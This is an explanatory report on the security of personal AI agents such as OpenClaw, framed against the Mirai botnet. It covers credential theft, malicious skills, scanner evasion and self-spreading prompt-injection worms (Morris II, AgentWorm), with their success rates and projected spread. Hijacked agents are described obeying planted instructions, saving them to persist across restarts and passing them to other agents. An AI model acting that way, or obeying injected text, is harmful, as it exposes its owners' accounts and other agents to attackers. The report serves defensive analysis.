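A new agent with no connected accounts is of little use to a thief, and the risk grows with each connection. Dots are on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise customers, so employees can have an agent before anyone has decided whether they need one. This default is less secure than leaving Dots off, but much less dangerous than also giving the agent access to everyone's mailbox from the start.

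Confirmation protects users only if they read what they are approving. OpenClaw's developers found that asking a human about every unfamiliar command was "noisy for busy agents", so they added a model to review commands first. The same trade-off applies to vendor-hosted agents. A user who approves 40 harmless actions a day may approve the next one without looking. It makes more sense to ask only about actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending money or giving another app access to an account.

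Agents that act on their own initiative pose a further risk, because nobody may be watching when they read a hostile email. If the agent can read and summarise email on its own but must ask before sending any, the user can still refuse an injected instruction to forward the mailbox. That safeguard is lost if the agent can also send email without asking.

Users of vendor-hosted agents have fewer ways to undo the protections. They can't remove Muse's checkpoint by following a bad online guide, because it is on Meta's servers. But the provider's choices affect far more people. If Meta let Muse send email without confirmation by default, and nine in ten of the 10 million people who had set it up kept the new default, the change would affect 9 million agents, 18 times the highest published count of exposed OpenClaw copies.

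## What credentials do agents hold, and what happens when they are stolen?

An agent's credentials are valuable in themselves because they open the owner's accounts. A thief who has copied them may have no further use for the agent or the computer it runs on. The passwords Mirai used, by contrast, only gave access to devices that held little worth stealing.

### What an agent stores, and where

OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* lists what the program keeps on the owner's computer. Most of it is in a single folder, and OpenClaw's advice is to assume that anything there may contain secrets. The credentials include API keys, which are tokens that let software use a service such as a language model, often for a fee.

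| Credential | What a thief could do with it | Where OpenClaw keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway token | Control the agent, if the thief can reach it | Main configuration file |
| Model login or API key | Run a language model at the owner's expense | Agent's database or configuration |
| WhatsApp session | Read and send messages as the owner | Credentials folder |
| Telegram, Discord or Slack token | Act as the agent's account on that service | Configuration or environment settings |
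| Tokens for other connected services | Use those services within the permissions granted | Shared database |
| Signed-in browser session | Use a website as the owner without a password | Browser profile |

Saved conversations can contain more secrets, because users sometimes paste passwords into a chat.

OpenClaw protects these files mainly with permissions that stop other users of the computer from reading them. It also recommends encrypting the whole disk, which helps if someone steals a laptop that is switched off. Neither measure stops malware running under the owner's account, or an agent that can run commands there, from reading the files. Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents*, found that OpenClaw frequently kept API keys in unencrypted text files or databases. NVIDIA's NemoClaw software also relies on file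 permissions rather than encryption, according to the company's *Where does an AI coding agent store its API keys*.

Criminals have already collected such files, apparently by accident. Hudson Rock, a company that tracks password-stealing malware, found an infected computer from which a thief had copied the owner's OpenClaw folder. The malware searched for promising file types and folder names and was not written for OpenClaw, but it took the gateway token, the private key that identified the owner's device, and the agent's memory files. The thief could use the token to connect from outside only if the gateway was reachable, but could read the memory files without breaking into anything else. This single case shows that the theft is easy, but not how often it happens.

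Some owners have made their own credentials public, with no malware involved. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites a March report by Brian Krebs that hundreds of exposed OpenClaw control pages were leaking complete configuration files, including API keys and account tokens. Those pages were a small fraction of the tens of thousands of OpenClaw copies that scans had found online.

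### Keeping the keys away from the agent

OpenClaw now lets owners keep many keys in a password manager and put only a reference in the configuration file. But "Plaintext still works", according to an older version of the documentation. Owners have to move each credential themselves, and copies in old backups remain readable. Owners cannot move some credentials, because the program has to renew them as it runs. OpenClaw lists WhatsApp sessions and some account logins among these exceptions.

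OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy* describes a stronger option, a proxy that hides keys from the agent. The owner ties each key to the one web address where it should work, such as OpenAI's. Commands that the agent runs receive a placeholder instead of the key. When a command sends a request, the proxy swaps in the real key only if the request is going to that address. If a prompt injection told the agent to send the key to a stranger's website, the stranger would not get the real key.

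The injection could still cause the agent to misuse the key at the permitted address, which the proxy does not prevent, according to OpenClaw's *Secrets*. The proxy is also off by default and does not cover commands run in the sandbox, so an owner whose command needs one of these keys must choose between the proxy and the sandbox.

Vendor-hosted agents do more of this by default, and an agent cannot leak a password or card number that it never receives. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) reports that when a dot logs in through the password manager 1Password, the language model never receives the password. Pogorelec's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) reports that OpenAI's payment service gives agents a stand-in for the card number.

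The signed-in session is harder to hide, because the agent needs it to do its work. Notebookcheck points out that ChatGPT's cloud browser keeps the session after a user signs in, though it does not store the password. Anyone who can give the agent orders while the session lasts can use the website without knowing the password.

### One link that gave away an agent

Owners of OpenClaw can control it from a browser page that stores the gateway token. Until late January 2026, a link to that page could also specify which gateway it should connect to, and the page would send the token to that address. If an attacker put the address of their own server in the link, an owner who opened it gave the token away. This flaw is CVE-2026-25253. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), it affected every version before 2026.1.29 and had a severity of 8.8 out of 10.

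OpenClaw's loopback address did not prevent the attack, because the owner's browser runs on the same computer as the gateway. *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), by depthfirst, the security company that reported the flaw, explains that the gateway also did not check which website had opened a connection. A malicious page could therefore use the owner's browser to reach a gateway that outsiders could not contact directly, and log in with the stolen token.

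The attack only required the owner to visit one web page. The stolen token carried administrator rights, so the attacker could switch off the approval prompts and the sandbox through OpenClaw's normal controls, then run any program on the computer.

The project fixed the flaw by requiring the user's confirmation before the page connects to a new gateway. depthfirst told owners to replace any token that might have leaked, since the update would not cancel a token that someone had already copied.

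Every old copy of OpenClaw had the same flaw, much as every camera of a given model had the same password. But Mirai could find new victims by scanning, while this attack needed an owner to open a page, so it would have spread only as fast as attackers could get OpenClaw users to open their links. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) does not list the flaw as known to have been exploited. That is mildly reassuring, though a thief who logs in with a valid token leaves few signs.

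Running the agent on a provider's servers does not rule out this type of attack. In July, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* that a single phishing link could have let an attacker create malicious agents in a business's ChatGPT workspace.

### The Moltbook exposure

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post and comment. On 31 January 2026 the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change its whole database. The key to the database was visible in the website's code. This is normal for the service Moltbook used, but Moltbook had not set the rules that limit what the key can access. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* says that Moltbook's founder had AI write all the code. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same mistake independently.

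The database held 1.5 million agent keys, but only about 17,000 people owned those agents, an average of 88 each. Nothing stopped one person from registering thousands of agents or posting as an agent by hand. The number of separate agent programs behind the accounts is unknown but was probably much smaller than 1.5 million.

The keys were for Moltbook itself. A thief could use them to post and send messages as any agent there, but not to open the owner's mailbox or run commands on the owner's computer. Press reports made it easy to overestimate this access. Fortune (2026) wrote of "API keys for 1.5 million agents", which could suggest keys to the owners' language models. 404 Media said that anyone could take control of the agents "to post whatever they want".

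More valuable keys also leaked, in smaller numbers. Wiz found 4,060 private conversations between agents in the database, and some contained working credentials for other services, including OpenAI keys. The agents or their owners had put these credentials in messages that were supposed to be private. An attacker could also have planted prompt injections by editing posts that thousands of agents were reading.

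Moltbook secured the main tables less than two hours after Wiz first contacted it, and closed the last gaps after just over three hours. Wiz deleted the data it had collected. It is not known whether anyone else had copied the keys before then.

Mirai had to log in to each device separately. At Moltbook, a mistake in one database would have given an attacker every account at once, however well the owners had configured their agents.

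### A botnet without any machines

An attacker with enough stolen tokens could run a botnet of accounts without controlling any devices. The attacker's own software would log in to the accounts and use them. If 10,000 stolen mailboxes could each send 200 messages a day without hitting a limit, they would send 2 million a day, many of them to people who know and trust the apparent sender. The attacker could also use the accounts to post at the same time, search old mail for financial details, or request password resets for other services.

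A botnet of stolen tokens would be useless for the DDoS attacks that made Mirai famous, because a token has no internet connection of its own and so adds no traffic. The tokens also don't give the attacker household IP addresses to hide behind. If one server logs in to thousands of mailboxes, the mail provider has a good chance of noticing. An attacker who also had a botnet of machines could avoid this by sending each login through a different home's internet connection.

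The defences differ too. Scanning the internet would not reveal a botnet of accounts, and antivirus software on the owner's computer would find nothing if the thief had copied the tokens and left no malware behind. Police could seize the attacker's server, but anyone with a copy of the tokens could carry on from another one. However, the company that runs the accounts can see all of the activity and shut it down without physical access to the owners' devices.

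### How far limits on tokens help

A service that issues tokens to agents can already limit what each one permits, make it expire, and cancel it from its own servers within minutes. That is an advantage over Mirai's targets, some of which had passwords that their owners could not change. But agents use these controls unevenly.

A token's scope is the set of actions it permits, so a thief could not send email with a token that can only read a calendar. ChatGPT can see balances in linked bank accounts but cannot make changes or see full account numbers, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Wants ChatGPT to View Your Bank Accounts*. OpenAI's business agents have a further barrier, since by default a person must approve any action that changes data, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*.

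Narrow scopes are less common where they would matter most. Anyone holding the OpenClaw token in CVE-2026-25253 could change the agent's safety settings, which is far more access than most daily tasks require. Before version 2026.3.22, even someone with read-only access to OpenClaw could see credentials stored in certain web addresses in its settings, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-35644* (2026). Narrow scopes also don't stop one add-on from reading another's keys if they can all read the same file. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* makes this argument about malicious skills that steal keys. Auth0 sells an alternative, but the argument holds for any keys an owner leaves in a shared file.

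An agent could also have accounts of its own. For an agent shared by a company's staff, OpenClaw advises against signing in with anyone's personal Apple or Google account. A thief would then get only what people had chosen to share with the agent. Separate accounts are less practical for a personal agent, because most people want one to deal with their own mail.

Credentials that expire can still give a thief lasting access. Many services issue an access token, which might last an hour, and a refresh token, which the software uses to get a new access token. Someone who intercepts only the access token loses access when it expires. OpenClaw keeps both tokens in the same database, so malware that copies the database file can keep renewing its access until someone cancels it. Browser sessions also expire, but some websites keep people signed in for weeks.

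Revocation does not have this weakness, but the owner has to discover the theft and know which credentials the agent held. Someone who had connected a mailbox, Slack, WhatsApp and a language model would need to revoke access at four services and replace the gateway token. Owners can also easily think they have revoked access when they haven't. OpenAI warns that changing an app's permissions in ChatGPT does not revoke access the user has already granted, and that the user must disconnect the account to stop future access.

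A provider such as OpenAI or Meta could in principle cut off every account connected to its agents after a breach. No company could do this for OpenClaw. Google could cancel the Google tokens that OpenClaw users hold, but it may not be able to tell which tokens those are, and it cannot end the users' Slack or WhatsApp sessions.

Closing Moltbook's exposed database did not invalidate keys that someone might already have copied. BeyondMachines' *Researcher Reports that AI Social Network Moltbook Leaks All AI Agent Authentication* says that Moltbook had no separate channel for sending owners new keys, so cancelling the old ones risked locking everyone out. The database had also exposed the codes that proved who owned each agent, which would have made it hard to tell owners from thieves. A service can cancel keys quickly only if it already has another way to recognise its users.

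Revoking credentials also cannot undo what the thief has already done. The thief keeps any copied emails and memory files, and payments may be impossible to recover. A rule that forwards new mail to the attacker, or an instruction planted in the agent's memory, can keep working after the owner has replaced every token. If malware is still on the computer, it can steal the new tokens as soon as the owner saves them.

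## Do updates and add-ons protect agents or expose them?

Many of the cameras that Mirai infected had no practical way to receive a fix. Developers often release fixes for personal agents, but whether an agent gets them depends on who runs it.

| | IoT device of 2016 | Self-hosted agent | Vendor-hosted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the fix | Often nobody | The project's developers | The provider |
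| Who installs it | The owner, if a fix exists | The owner, or an updater the owner has switched on | The provider |
| If the owner does nothing | The flaw stays | The flaw stays | The fix still arrives |
| Whom a bad release reaches | Few owners, since few update | Owners who update before the project withdraws it | Potentially everyone |

OpenClaw has an automatic updater, but it was off by default in September 2026, according to its documentation. Once an owner turns it on, the updater waits for the agent to finish its work, counts down one minute and restarts the program. If the agent is still busy after 15 minutes, the update goes ahead anyway. Automatic updates work only when OpenClaw runs as a managed background service. A copy started by hand in a terminal can display a notice about the new version, but it keeps running the old one.

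Some owners have good reason to leave the updater off, because a restart permanently closes their open terminal sessions and a new version might break something they rely on. But an owner who never thinks about updates is no better protected than the owner of a camera whose manufacturer never issued any.

### 470 advisories in 75 days

A security advisory is a notice that describes a flaw and usually lists the version that fixes it. Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University studied the 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026, just over six a day. A coordinated audit produced the first 73. Another 150 followed in the last 12 days of February, while the developers were still fixing the flaws from the first group, and 247 more came in March and April.

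| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 121 | 25.7% |
| Adapters for messaging apps | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules on which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tools for files, browsing and commands | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text that the model receives | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other | 6 | 1.3% |

The gateway also had the most serious flaws, with seven rated critical and 47 rated high. Only 11 advisories concern the text that the model receives, which is where prompt injection enters. This low count does not mean that injection is a minor problem, because advisories describe mistakes in code that a developer can correct, and no such correction will stop a model from following planted instructions.

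The paper's main finding is that OpenClaw had no central check on whom or what to trust. Each part ran its own checks, and the same mistake appeared in many of them. When checking senders against the owner's approved list, for example, several messaging adapters accepted a matching display name or username in place of the permanent account number. On the chat service Nextcloud Talk, anyone could change their display name to "alice" and pass as the approved user of that name. Thirteen advisories describe this mistake in different adapters. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared identity check would have prevented the mistake in all of them.

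The project's automated tests had not caught the problem, because the developers thought of name matching as a feature. One test checked that the Telegram adapter let in people whose usernames were on the list. After the fix, the developers reversed the test to check that the adapter kept them out.

The list of permitted commands had a different weakness because OpenClaw checked commands by their spelling. It blocked the option `--compress-program` for a sorting tool but allowed the abbreviation `--compress-prog`, which the tool also accepts. The developers fixed this gap and two similar ones separately between 22 and 24 February.

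Fixing flaws separately is a weak defence against attackers who combine flaws in different parts of the program. Together, the three flaws let an attacker take over the owner's computer. Fixing any one of them would have blocked that route, but a new flaw elsewhere could open another.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, found further evidence that OpenClaw's flaws recur. They wrote search rules based on 229 earlier advisories and tested them on 217 later ones. In one code-scanning tool, the rules caught 75% of the later flaws, while the tool's standard security rules caught 14%. In another, the figures were 67% and 22%. The rules also raised many false alarms on OpenClaw's current code, so people would have to check the results by hand.

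Zhang and colleagues counted 602 published advisories by 15 May. If the two studies counted in the same way, OpenClaw was still receiving more than four a day. This doesn't prove that it is less secure than its competitors, because its popularity attracted researchers and its open code lets them inspect it. Developers can also fix a flaw once someone has reported it, whereas a closed product could have as many flaws without publishing any advisories.

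### How quickly owners install fixes

At roughly six advisories a day, an owner who updated OpenClaw once a week would have had about 44 new ones to catch up on each time. Delaying updates is riskier with open-source software because anyone can read the fix and learn what the flaw was. Suwansathit and colleagues compared the code before and after each repair to work out the mechanism behind many of the flaws, and attackers can do the same.

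Nobody appears to have published figures on how quickly OpenClaw users install fixes. The closest evidence is a scan by SecurityScorecard. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 9 February that the company had found exposed control panels at 28,663 internet addresses and considered 12,812 of the copies vulnerable to remote code execution. According to Techzine, most of the copies it identified predated the 29 January release, which fixed several serious flaws, including the one that let an attacker steal the gateway token with a single link.

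Most of these owners had therefore not updated within about 11 days, but a single scan cannot show whether they updated later. Owners who leave a control panel open to the internet may also be slower to update than others. Repeated scans that recorded version numbers could show how quickly old copies disappear. Cruz found that Moltbot copies kept increasing after the name change, which may mean that old copies are disappearing slowly.

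Cloud and hosting companies could at least warn many of these owners, which was rarely possible with Mirai's cameras. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures*, by the security company Hunt.io, found 98.6% of 17,470 exposed copies on the networks of such companies, which have contact details for their customers.

### Skills as a second update channel

An owner who installs every OpenClaw release on the first day may still be running code and instructions that the project's developers never saw. These come from skills, which are add-ons that their authors can change after people have started using them. In *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the skill format that OpenClaw shares with several dozen other agent products and found that an owner's approval of a skill also covers later versions, even harmful ones. Suwansathit and colleagues add that OpenClaw installed skills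 without checking a digital signature, which could have revealed tampering.

Some skill authors can change what an agent does without publishing a new version. A skill can tell the agent to read a web page for further instructions, and whoever controls the page can rewrite it at any time. Li and colleagues describe a June 2026 test of this by the company Air Security. Its researchers got a harmless-looking skill accepted into a community collection and advertised it on Instagram to designers and marketers. They then changed the web page it pointed to and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. Every security scanner had cleared the skill because its own files contained nothing malicious. The company also surveyed 142,836 published skills and found that about one in eight relied on outside instructions that someone could change in this way.

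A registry can take down a malicious skill, but it can't delete the copies on people's computers. In July 2026, a skill that stole developers' credentials reached more than 1.7 million installations through skills.sh, a registry separate from OpenClaw's. The companies hosting the skill removed it within 12 hours of hearing about it, but the installed copies remained. If a skill fetches its instructions remotely, an attacker can keep updating the agents that installed it even after the registry takes it down.

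### The ClawHavoc campaign

ClawHub is OpenClaw's official skill registry. On 1 February 2026 the security company Koi Security announced that it had examined 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones, including 335 from a campaign it called ClawHavoc (The Hacker News, 2026). By 5 February the count had risen to at least 1,184, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, which also searched the registry's history for skills already removed. Twelve accounts had published all the skills in Antiy's count. Two of them had published 90% of the total, with 677 from hightower6eu and 390 from the other.

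The first malicious skill, a supposed trading bot for the betting site Polymarket, appeared on 27 January. Three more followed over the next two days. On 31 January, seven accounts published 386 malicious skills, and one of those accounts, hightower6eu, published 354 of them.

Nearly all the skills in Koi's count relied on the same trick. Each came with documentation for a plausible tool, such as a cryptocurrency wallet tracker or a YouTube summariser. In many cases the documentation ran to 500 lines or more, and Antiy suspects that the attackers used AI to write it. Its "Prerequisites" section contained instructions to install a helper program first. Windows users got a link to a password-protected archive, whose contents virus scanners could not scan. Mac users got a command to paste into the terminal, which installed Atomic Stealer, a program that collects saved passwords, browser sessions,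 login keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

Suwansathit and colleagues analyzed an OpenClaw add-on, or skill, that claimed to fetch data from Yahoo Finance but didn't. Because OpenClaw treats a skill's text as trusted, the agent passed on the installation instructions as if they were its own advice. When the owner followed them and ran the program personally, OpenClaw's restrictions on commands did not help.

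Other malicious skills could act without the owner's help. One posed as a weather assistant and sent the attacker the file where OpenClaw kept its keys to paid AI services. Another contained code that could open a connection for the attacker to run commands on the owner's computer. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes skills from the same period that posed as automatic updaters. These skills set up a scheduled task that kept contacting the attacker's server even after the owner had deleted the skill, so the attacker still had a working command-and-control channel to the computer.

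Publishing all this took the attackers almost no effort. According to Antiy, they only needed a GitHub account at least one week old. Nobody reviewed skills before they went online or checked who the publisher was. A skill can be a single text file, so an attacker could publish much the same package hundreds of times under different names. If ClawHub banned an account, its owner could open another and wait a week, or have spares ready. Stricter rules were possible. In 2023 and 2024, OpenAI reviewed every ChatGPT plugin before listing it, although few people wrote or used plugins.

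The number of victims is unknown. Sixty of the skills were still online when Antiy published its report, and they had 14,285 downloads in total, an average of 238 each. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) gives second-hand totals of 247,000 installations and $2.3 million in stolen cryptocurrency. The installation total averages 209 per skill, close enough to Antiy's average that it may be a count of downloads. Li and colleagues report that the attackers inflated download numbers to climb the rankings, and many people who downloaded a skill would never have run the fake helper. The number of infected computers could therefore be much lower than 247,000.

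### What ClawHub changed, and how well its scanners work

OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, quickly added a way to report skills. ClawHub now hides any skill that three different users have reported. This may catch obvious malware, but only after someone notices it, and three accounts working together could hide a competitor's legitimate skill. OpenClaw then began sending every published skill to VirusTotal, which combines the results of many virus scanners. ClawHub also introduced its own scanner, ClawScan. In June, OpenClaw added a tool from NVIDIA that looks for hidden instructions, and a "Skill Card" that shows what each skill does and where it came from.

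Unit 42 found five malicious skills that had got past the first of these measures between February and May. One hid its malware at the start of a file and followed it with 22 megabytes of padding, because many scanners skip very large files. Another, published on 17 May, used the ClawHavoc trick almost unchanged with a new server, and ClawHub's automated check passed it. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

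Five is few for a registry of this size, but one team's search cannot show how many others remained. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, tried to measure the scanners' reliability directly. They found that ClawHub had nearly doubled in 91 days, from 33,399 skills in March to 65,175 in June. By June, 78% of skills had no stars or comments from users. Yet 85% of the skills whose text they could read mentioned at least one sensitive capability, most often running commands or using the network. These skills need review, but many useful skills require such capabilities, so the 85% is not an estimate of how many are dangerous.

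ClawHub displayed results from three scanners. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked, but all three flagged only 446. To find out which scanner was right, two reviewers examined 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results and decided which deserved a closer look.

| Scanner | Share of the reviewers' problem skills it flagged | Share of its flags the reviewers agreed with |
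|---|---|---|
| AI-based scanner | 61% | 67% |
| Static analysis, which examines the files without running them | 22% | 75% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% |

The reviewers thought that 24% of the skills no scanner had flagged deserved a closer look. A "Pass" label is therefore weak evidence that a skill is safe. But the reviewers flagged skills that handled money or private data carelessly as well as malware, and VirusTotal could miss many of the careless ones and still be good at finding viruses. The 180 skills also came from only 276 whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive from March, so the percentages may not hold for the whole registry.

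Download counts might be a better guide to where human reviewers should start. The most popular 1% of skills, about 650 of them, accounted for 21% of ClawHub's 62 million downloads. A small team could read 650 skills, though it would have to reread each one whenever it changed. These skills are also the most worth hijacking, because they averaged about 20,000 downloads each, far more than the 238 for Antiy's sixty malicious skills.

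This kind of check has become harder for outsiders to repeat. While Xiong and Zhang were working, the public archive of ClawHub's skill files went offline and the registry stopped showing the text of users' comments.

### When one release reaches every agent

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its protection software for Windows. The update crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines, banks and hospitals lost the use of their systems. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix the computers that had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

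The CrowdStrike outage was an accident, but an attacker who could publish an update for Muse could deliberately add instructions to every agent while leaving it working normally. The update channel would then serve as a command-and-control channel, and the attacker would not have to scan for devices, guess passwords or persuade anyone to install a skill. Taking over the release process of a company like Meta is much harder than publishing on ClawHub, and Meta could use the same channel to undo the damage once it had regained control.

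Providers can reduce the risk by releasing updates in stages. If Meta sent each new version to 1% of 10 million agents and waited a day, a version that crashed would affect 100,000 agents instead of all of them. But if the new version were an urgent security fix, the other 9.9 million would stay vulnerable for that day. Staging also works less well against a deliberate attack, since a malicious version could behave normally until everyone had installed it.

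OpenClaw's updater has some protection of this kind. On the standard release channel, it adds a delay and a random offset so that copies don't all update at once. In managed installations, the old version keeps running while the updater checks the new one. This check can catch a release that fails to start, but probably not one that starts normally and then steals passwords.

Owners who leave automatic updates off are less likely to receive a bad release before the project withdraws it, but they keep every flaw the project has already fixed and publicly described. Several new advisories appeared each day in the spring of 2026, so for most owners those known flaws were probably the greater danger and it was probably safer to turn automatic updates on.

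## Can a hijack spread across many agents?

To build a botnet of agents, an attacker has to hijack thousands of them without working on each one separately. One way is agent-to-agent spread, in which each hijacked agent passes the attacker's instructions to other agents. The other is a broadcast, in which the attacker plants instructions in one place, such as a skill or a code repository, and many agents fetch them from there. Mirai resembled agent-to-agent spread in that its bots found new devices to infect, while the ClawHavoc skills were a broadcast.

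A hijack that spreads from agent to agent can speed up as it goes, because each hijacked agent helps to recruit more. A hijack broadcast through posted material captures only the agents that fetch it, and stops recruiting when someone takes the material down.

### Morris II

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) were the first to demonstrate agent-to-agent spread, in *Here Comes The AI Worm*. They named their laboratory worm Morris II, after the Morris worm of 1988. It targeted an email assistant they had built, which stored every incoming message. When the assistant wrote an email, it looked up old messages that seemed relevant and gave them to a language model along with the task.

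The attacker's email contained instructions for the model to copy those instructions into its reply and add private details from the user's other emails. The recipient's assistant then stored the reply and could repeat the process. An infected assistant compromised a new one about once in every five emails it wrote.

The test used 2,000 real messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the result as proof that such a worm is feasible, but notes that nobody has observed one on public email systems. The attack works only if an assistant automatically stores and retrieves strangers' messages.

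To spread, the worm's text must appear in both what the model reads and what it writes, which gives defenders a way to detect it. Cohen and colleagues built a filter that looks for this overlap. It caught every worm message in their main test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. At that rate, an assistant that writes 200 harmless emails a week would have three wrongly flagged.

More recent models can also copy an attack into their output. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes OpenAI's findings with GPT-Red, a system that searches for attacks automatically. Agents running versions of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 copied injections into outgoing emails, files and Slack messages. This happened only in simulation, and OpenAI's examples show a single agent copying the text, without a second agent picking it up.

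### AgentWorm

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, tested a worm on real agent software. They ran several copies of an unmodified March 2026 release of OpenClaw on one computer that was cut off from outside networks, and linked the copies through a simulated chat channel.

An infected agent tried to get a second agent to save the attacker's instructions in a file that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session. After a restart, the second agent was supposed to carry out a task for the attacker and pass the instructions on. A trial counted as a success only if the second agent did all three.

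The researchers tried three routes of infection: a link to a web page, a recommended skill and a direct message. They combined each route with three tasks, which were collecting information about the computer, wasting its resources and fetching further orders from the attacker's website. They tested each combination 50 times on each of five language models, for a total of 2,250 trials.

| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | Overall |
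|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All five | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

GLM-5 and Nemotron resisted most web pages and direct messages but accepted about nine in ten malicious skills. The researchers supplied those skills, so the 82% figure doesn't include the step of getting a skill past ClawHub's scanners. Fetching orders from the attacker's website is the most important task for a botnet because it creates a command-and-control channel, and it succeeded in 57% of trials.

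The overall success rate also depends on repeated attempts. An infected agent could make three attempts on each target, with up to eight conversational turns in each. The first attempt succeeded 46% of the time on average, ranging from 22% for Kimi to 62% for Minimax. In a real group chat, someone might notice an agent that kept asking another to change its settings.

Once an agent had saved the instructions, it never removed them by itself. They were still there after five restarts in all 90 tests.

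The team also followed 90 chains of infection from agent to agent, each for up to five hops. Chains averaged 4.8 hops through skills and 4.1 through web pages, but only 3.0 through direct messages. Agents partly reworded the direct messages they passed on, and the wording grew weaker along the way. An order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a peer, which later agents were more likely to ignore.

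A skill or web page reaches every agent unchanged, but defenders have only one thing to take down. The chain tests used Minimax, the model that was easiest to infect, so chains among other models would probably be shorter.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, saw a similar drift when they tried to spread beliefs and goals from agent to agent in chains of up to ten hops. Some messages kept spreading after losing their original content. A botnet's operator would have little use for agents that passed on text but no longer followed orders. Attackers can reduce the drift, though. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, used language models to find wording that survived summarising and paraphrasing better than ordinary text.

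### What stopped the worm

OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default, but when Zhang and colleagues turned it on, no AgentWorm attack succeeded on any of the four models they used for this part of the study. The protection didn't depend on the model recognising the attack, because an agent that was fooled could change only a temporary copy of its files, which disappeared at the end of the session.

Restricting which commands the agent could run was much less effective at stopping the spread. It blocked all the attacker's tasks, but agents still saved the instructions in 75% of trials, compared with 79% without the restriction, and 70% passed them on. An agent like this would seem to work normally to its owner while infecting others.

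Written warnings helped somewhat. The researchers added security instructions that OpenClaw users had published, and the strictest version cut the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. Papadopoulos and colleagues had much more success with a brief warning about self-spreading ideas, which made agents almost immune.

Differences between the two attacks may explain the gap. AgentWorm's instructions looked like routine set-up steps and could end up in the same file as the warning, where the model gave both equal weight. The harmful messages in *Mind Viruses* promoted causes such as AI supremacy over humans, which a warned model can probably recognise more easily. A warning is worth adding because it takes little effort, but it is a poor substitute for a sandbox.

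Zhang and colleagues collected 104 OpenClaw settings files published on GitHub to see how many owners use these protections. Of the 82 files they could read, 51 required a login to the gateway, three restricted commands and none turned on the sandbox. The login does not stop this worm, because the worm arrives through chats that the agent is allowed to read.

Published files are not a random sample of installations. Many were templates, and only 14 of the files collected came from active deployments. Even in a random sample of 82 files, finding no sandbox would be compatible with up to about 4% of owners using one. Still, few owners are likely to use a protection that they have to switch on themselves.

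### When an outbreak grows

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, R, the average number of new cases that each case causes. For agents, a simple version is:

R = contacts × success rate

A contact here is an uninfected agent that receives the attacker's instructions. Suppose each infected agent has one such contact before its owner cleans it up, and the attack succeeds 63% of the time, as AgentWorm did overall. Each infected agent then causes 0.63 new infections on average, so R is 0.63. Those infections cause 0.63 × 0.63, or about 0.40, more, and so on. The outbreak dies out after reaching an average of 1 / (1 − 0.63), or about 2.7, agents, including the one that started it.

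With two contacts per infected agent, R is 1.26 and the outbreak grows. An outbreak that starts from one agent would produce about 10 new infections in the tenth round and about 100 in the twentieth. Outbreaks grow when each infected agent has more than about 1.6 contacts (1 / 0.63). That threshold would be 1.2 for agents running Minimax and 2.5 for those running Kimi.

At an R of 1.26, new infections double every three rounds. If each round took a day, doubling would take three days, compared with 76 minutes for Mirai early on. Zha and Wang found that the speed of their worm depended mainly on how often agents checked for work, so a round could also take minutes, which would leave owners and developers far less time to react.

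Zhang and colleagues projected how AgentWorm might spread among 40,000 copies of OpenClaw, the number active in April 2026 according to the project's own usage data. If owners cleaned up 5% of infected agents each round, at least 95% of all agents would be infected once the outbreak levelled off. If they cleaned up half each round, the share would still be between 37% and 58%, depending on the model.

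These projections assume that every agent meets five others per round, a number the researchers chose rather than measured. When each agent met only one other per round and half the infected agents were cleaned up each round, the outbreak in their model died out. Many personal agents deal mostly with their owners and rarely meet other agents, so five is probably too high for most of them. It may be realistic for agents that share busy group chats or post on a network such as Moltbook.

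### How a mix of models slows a worm

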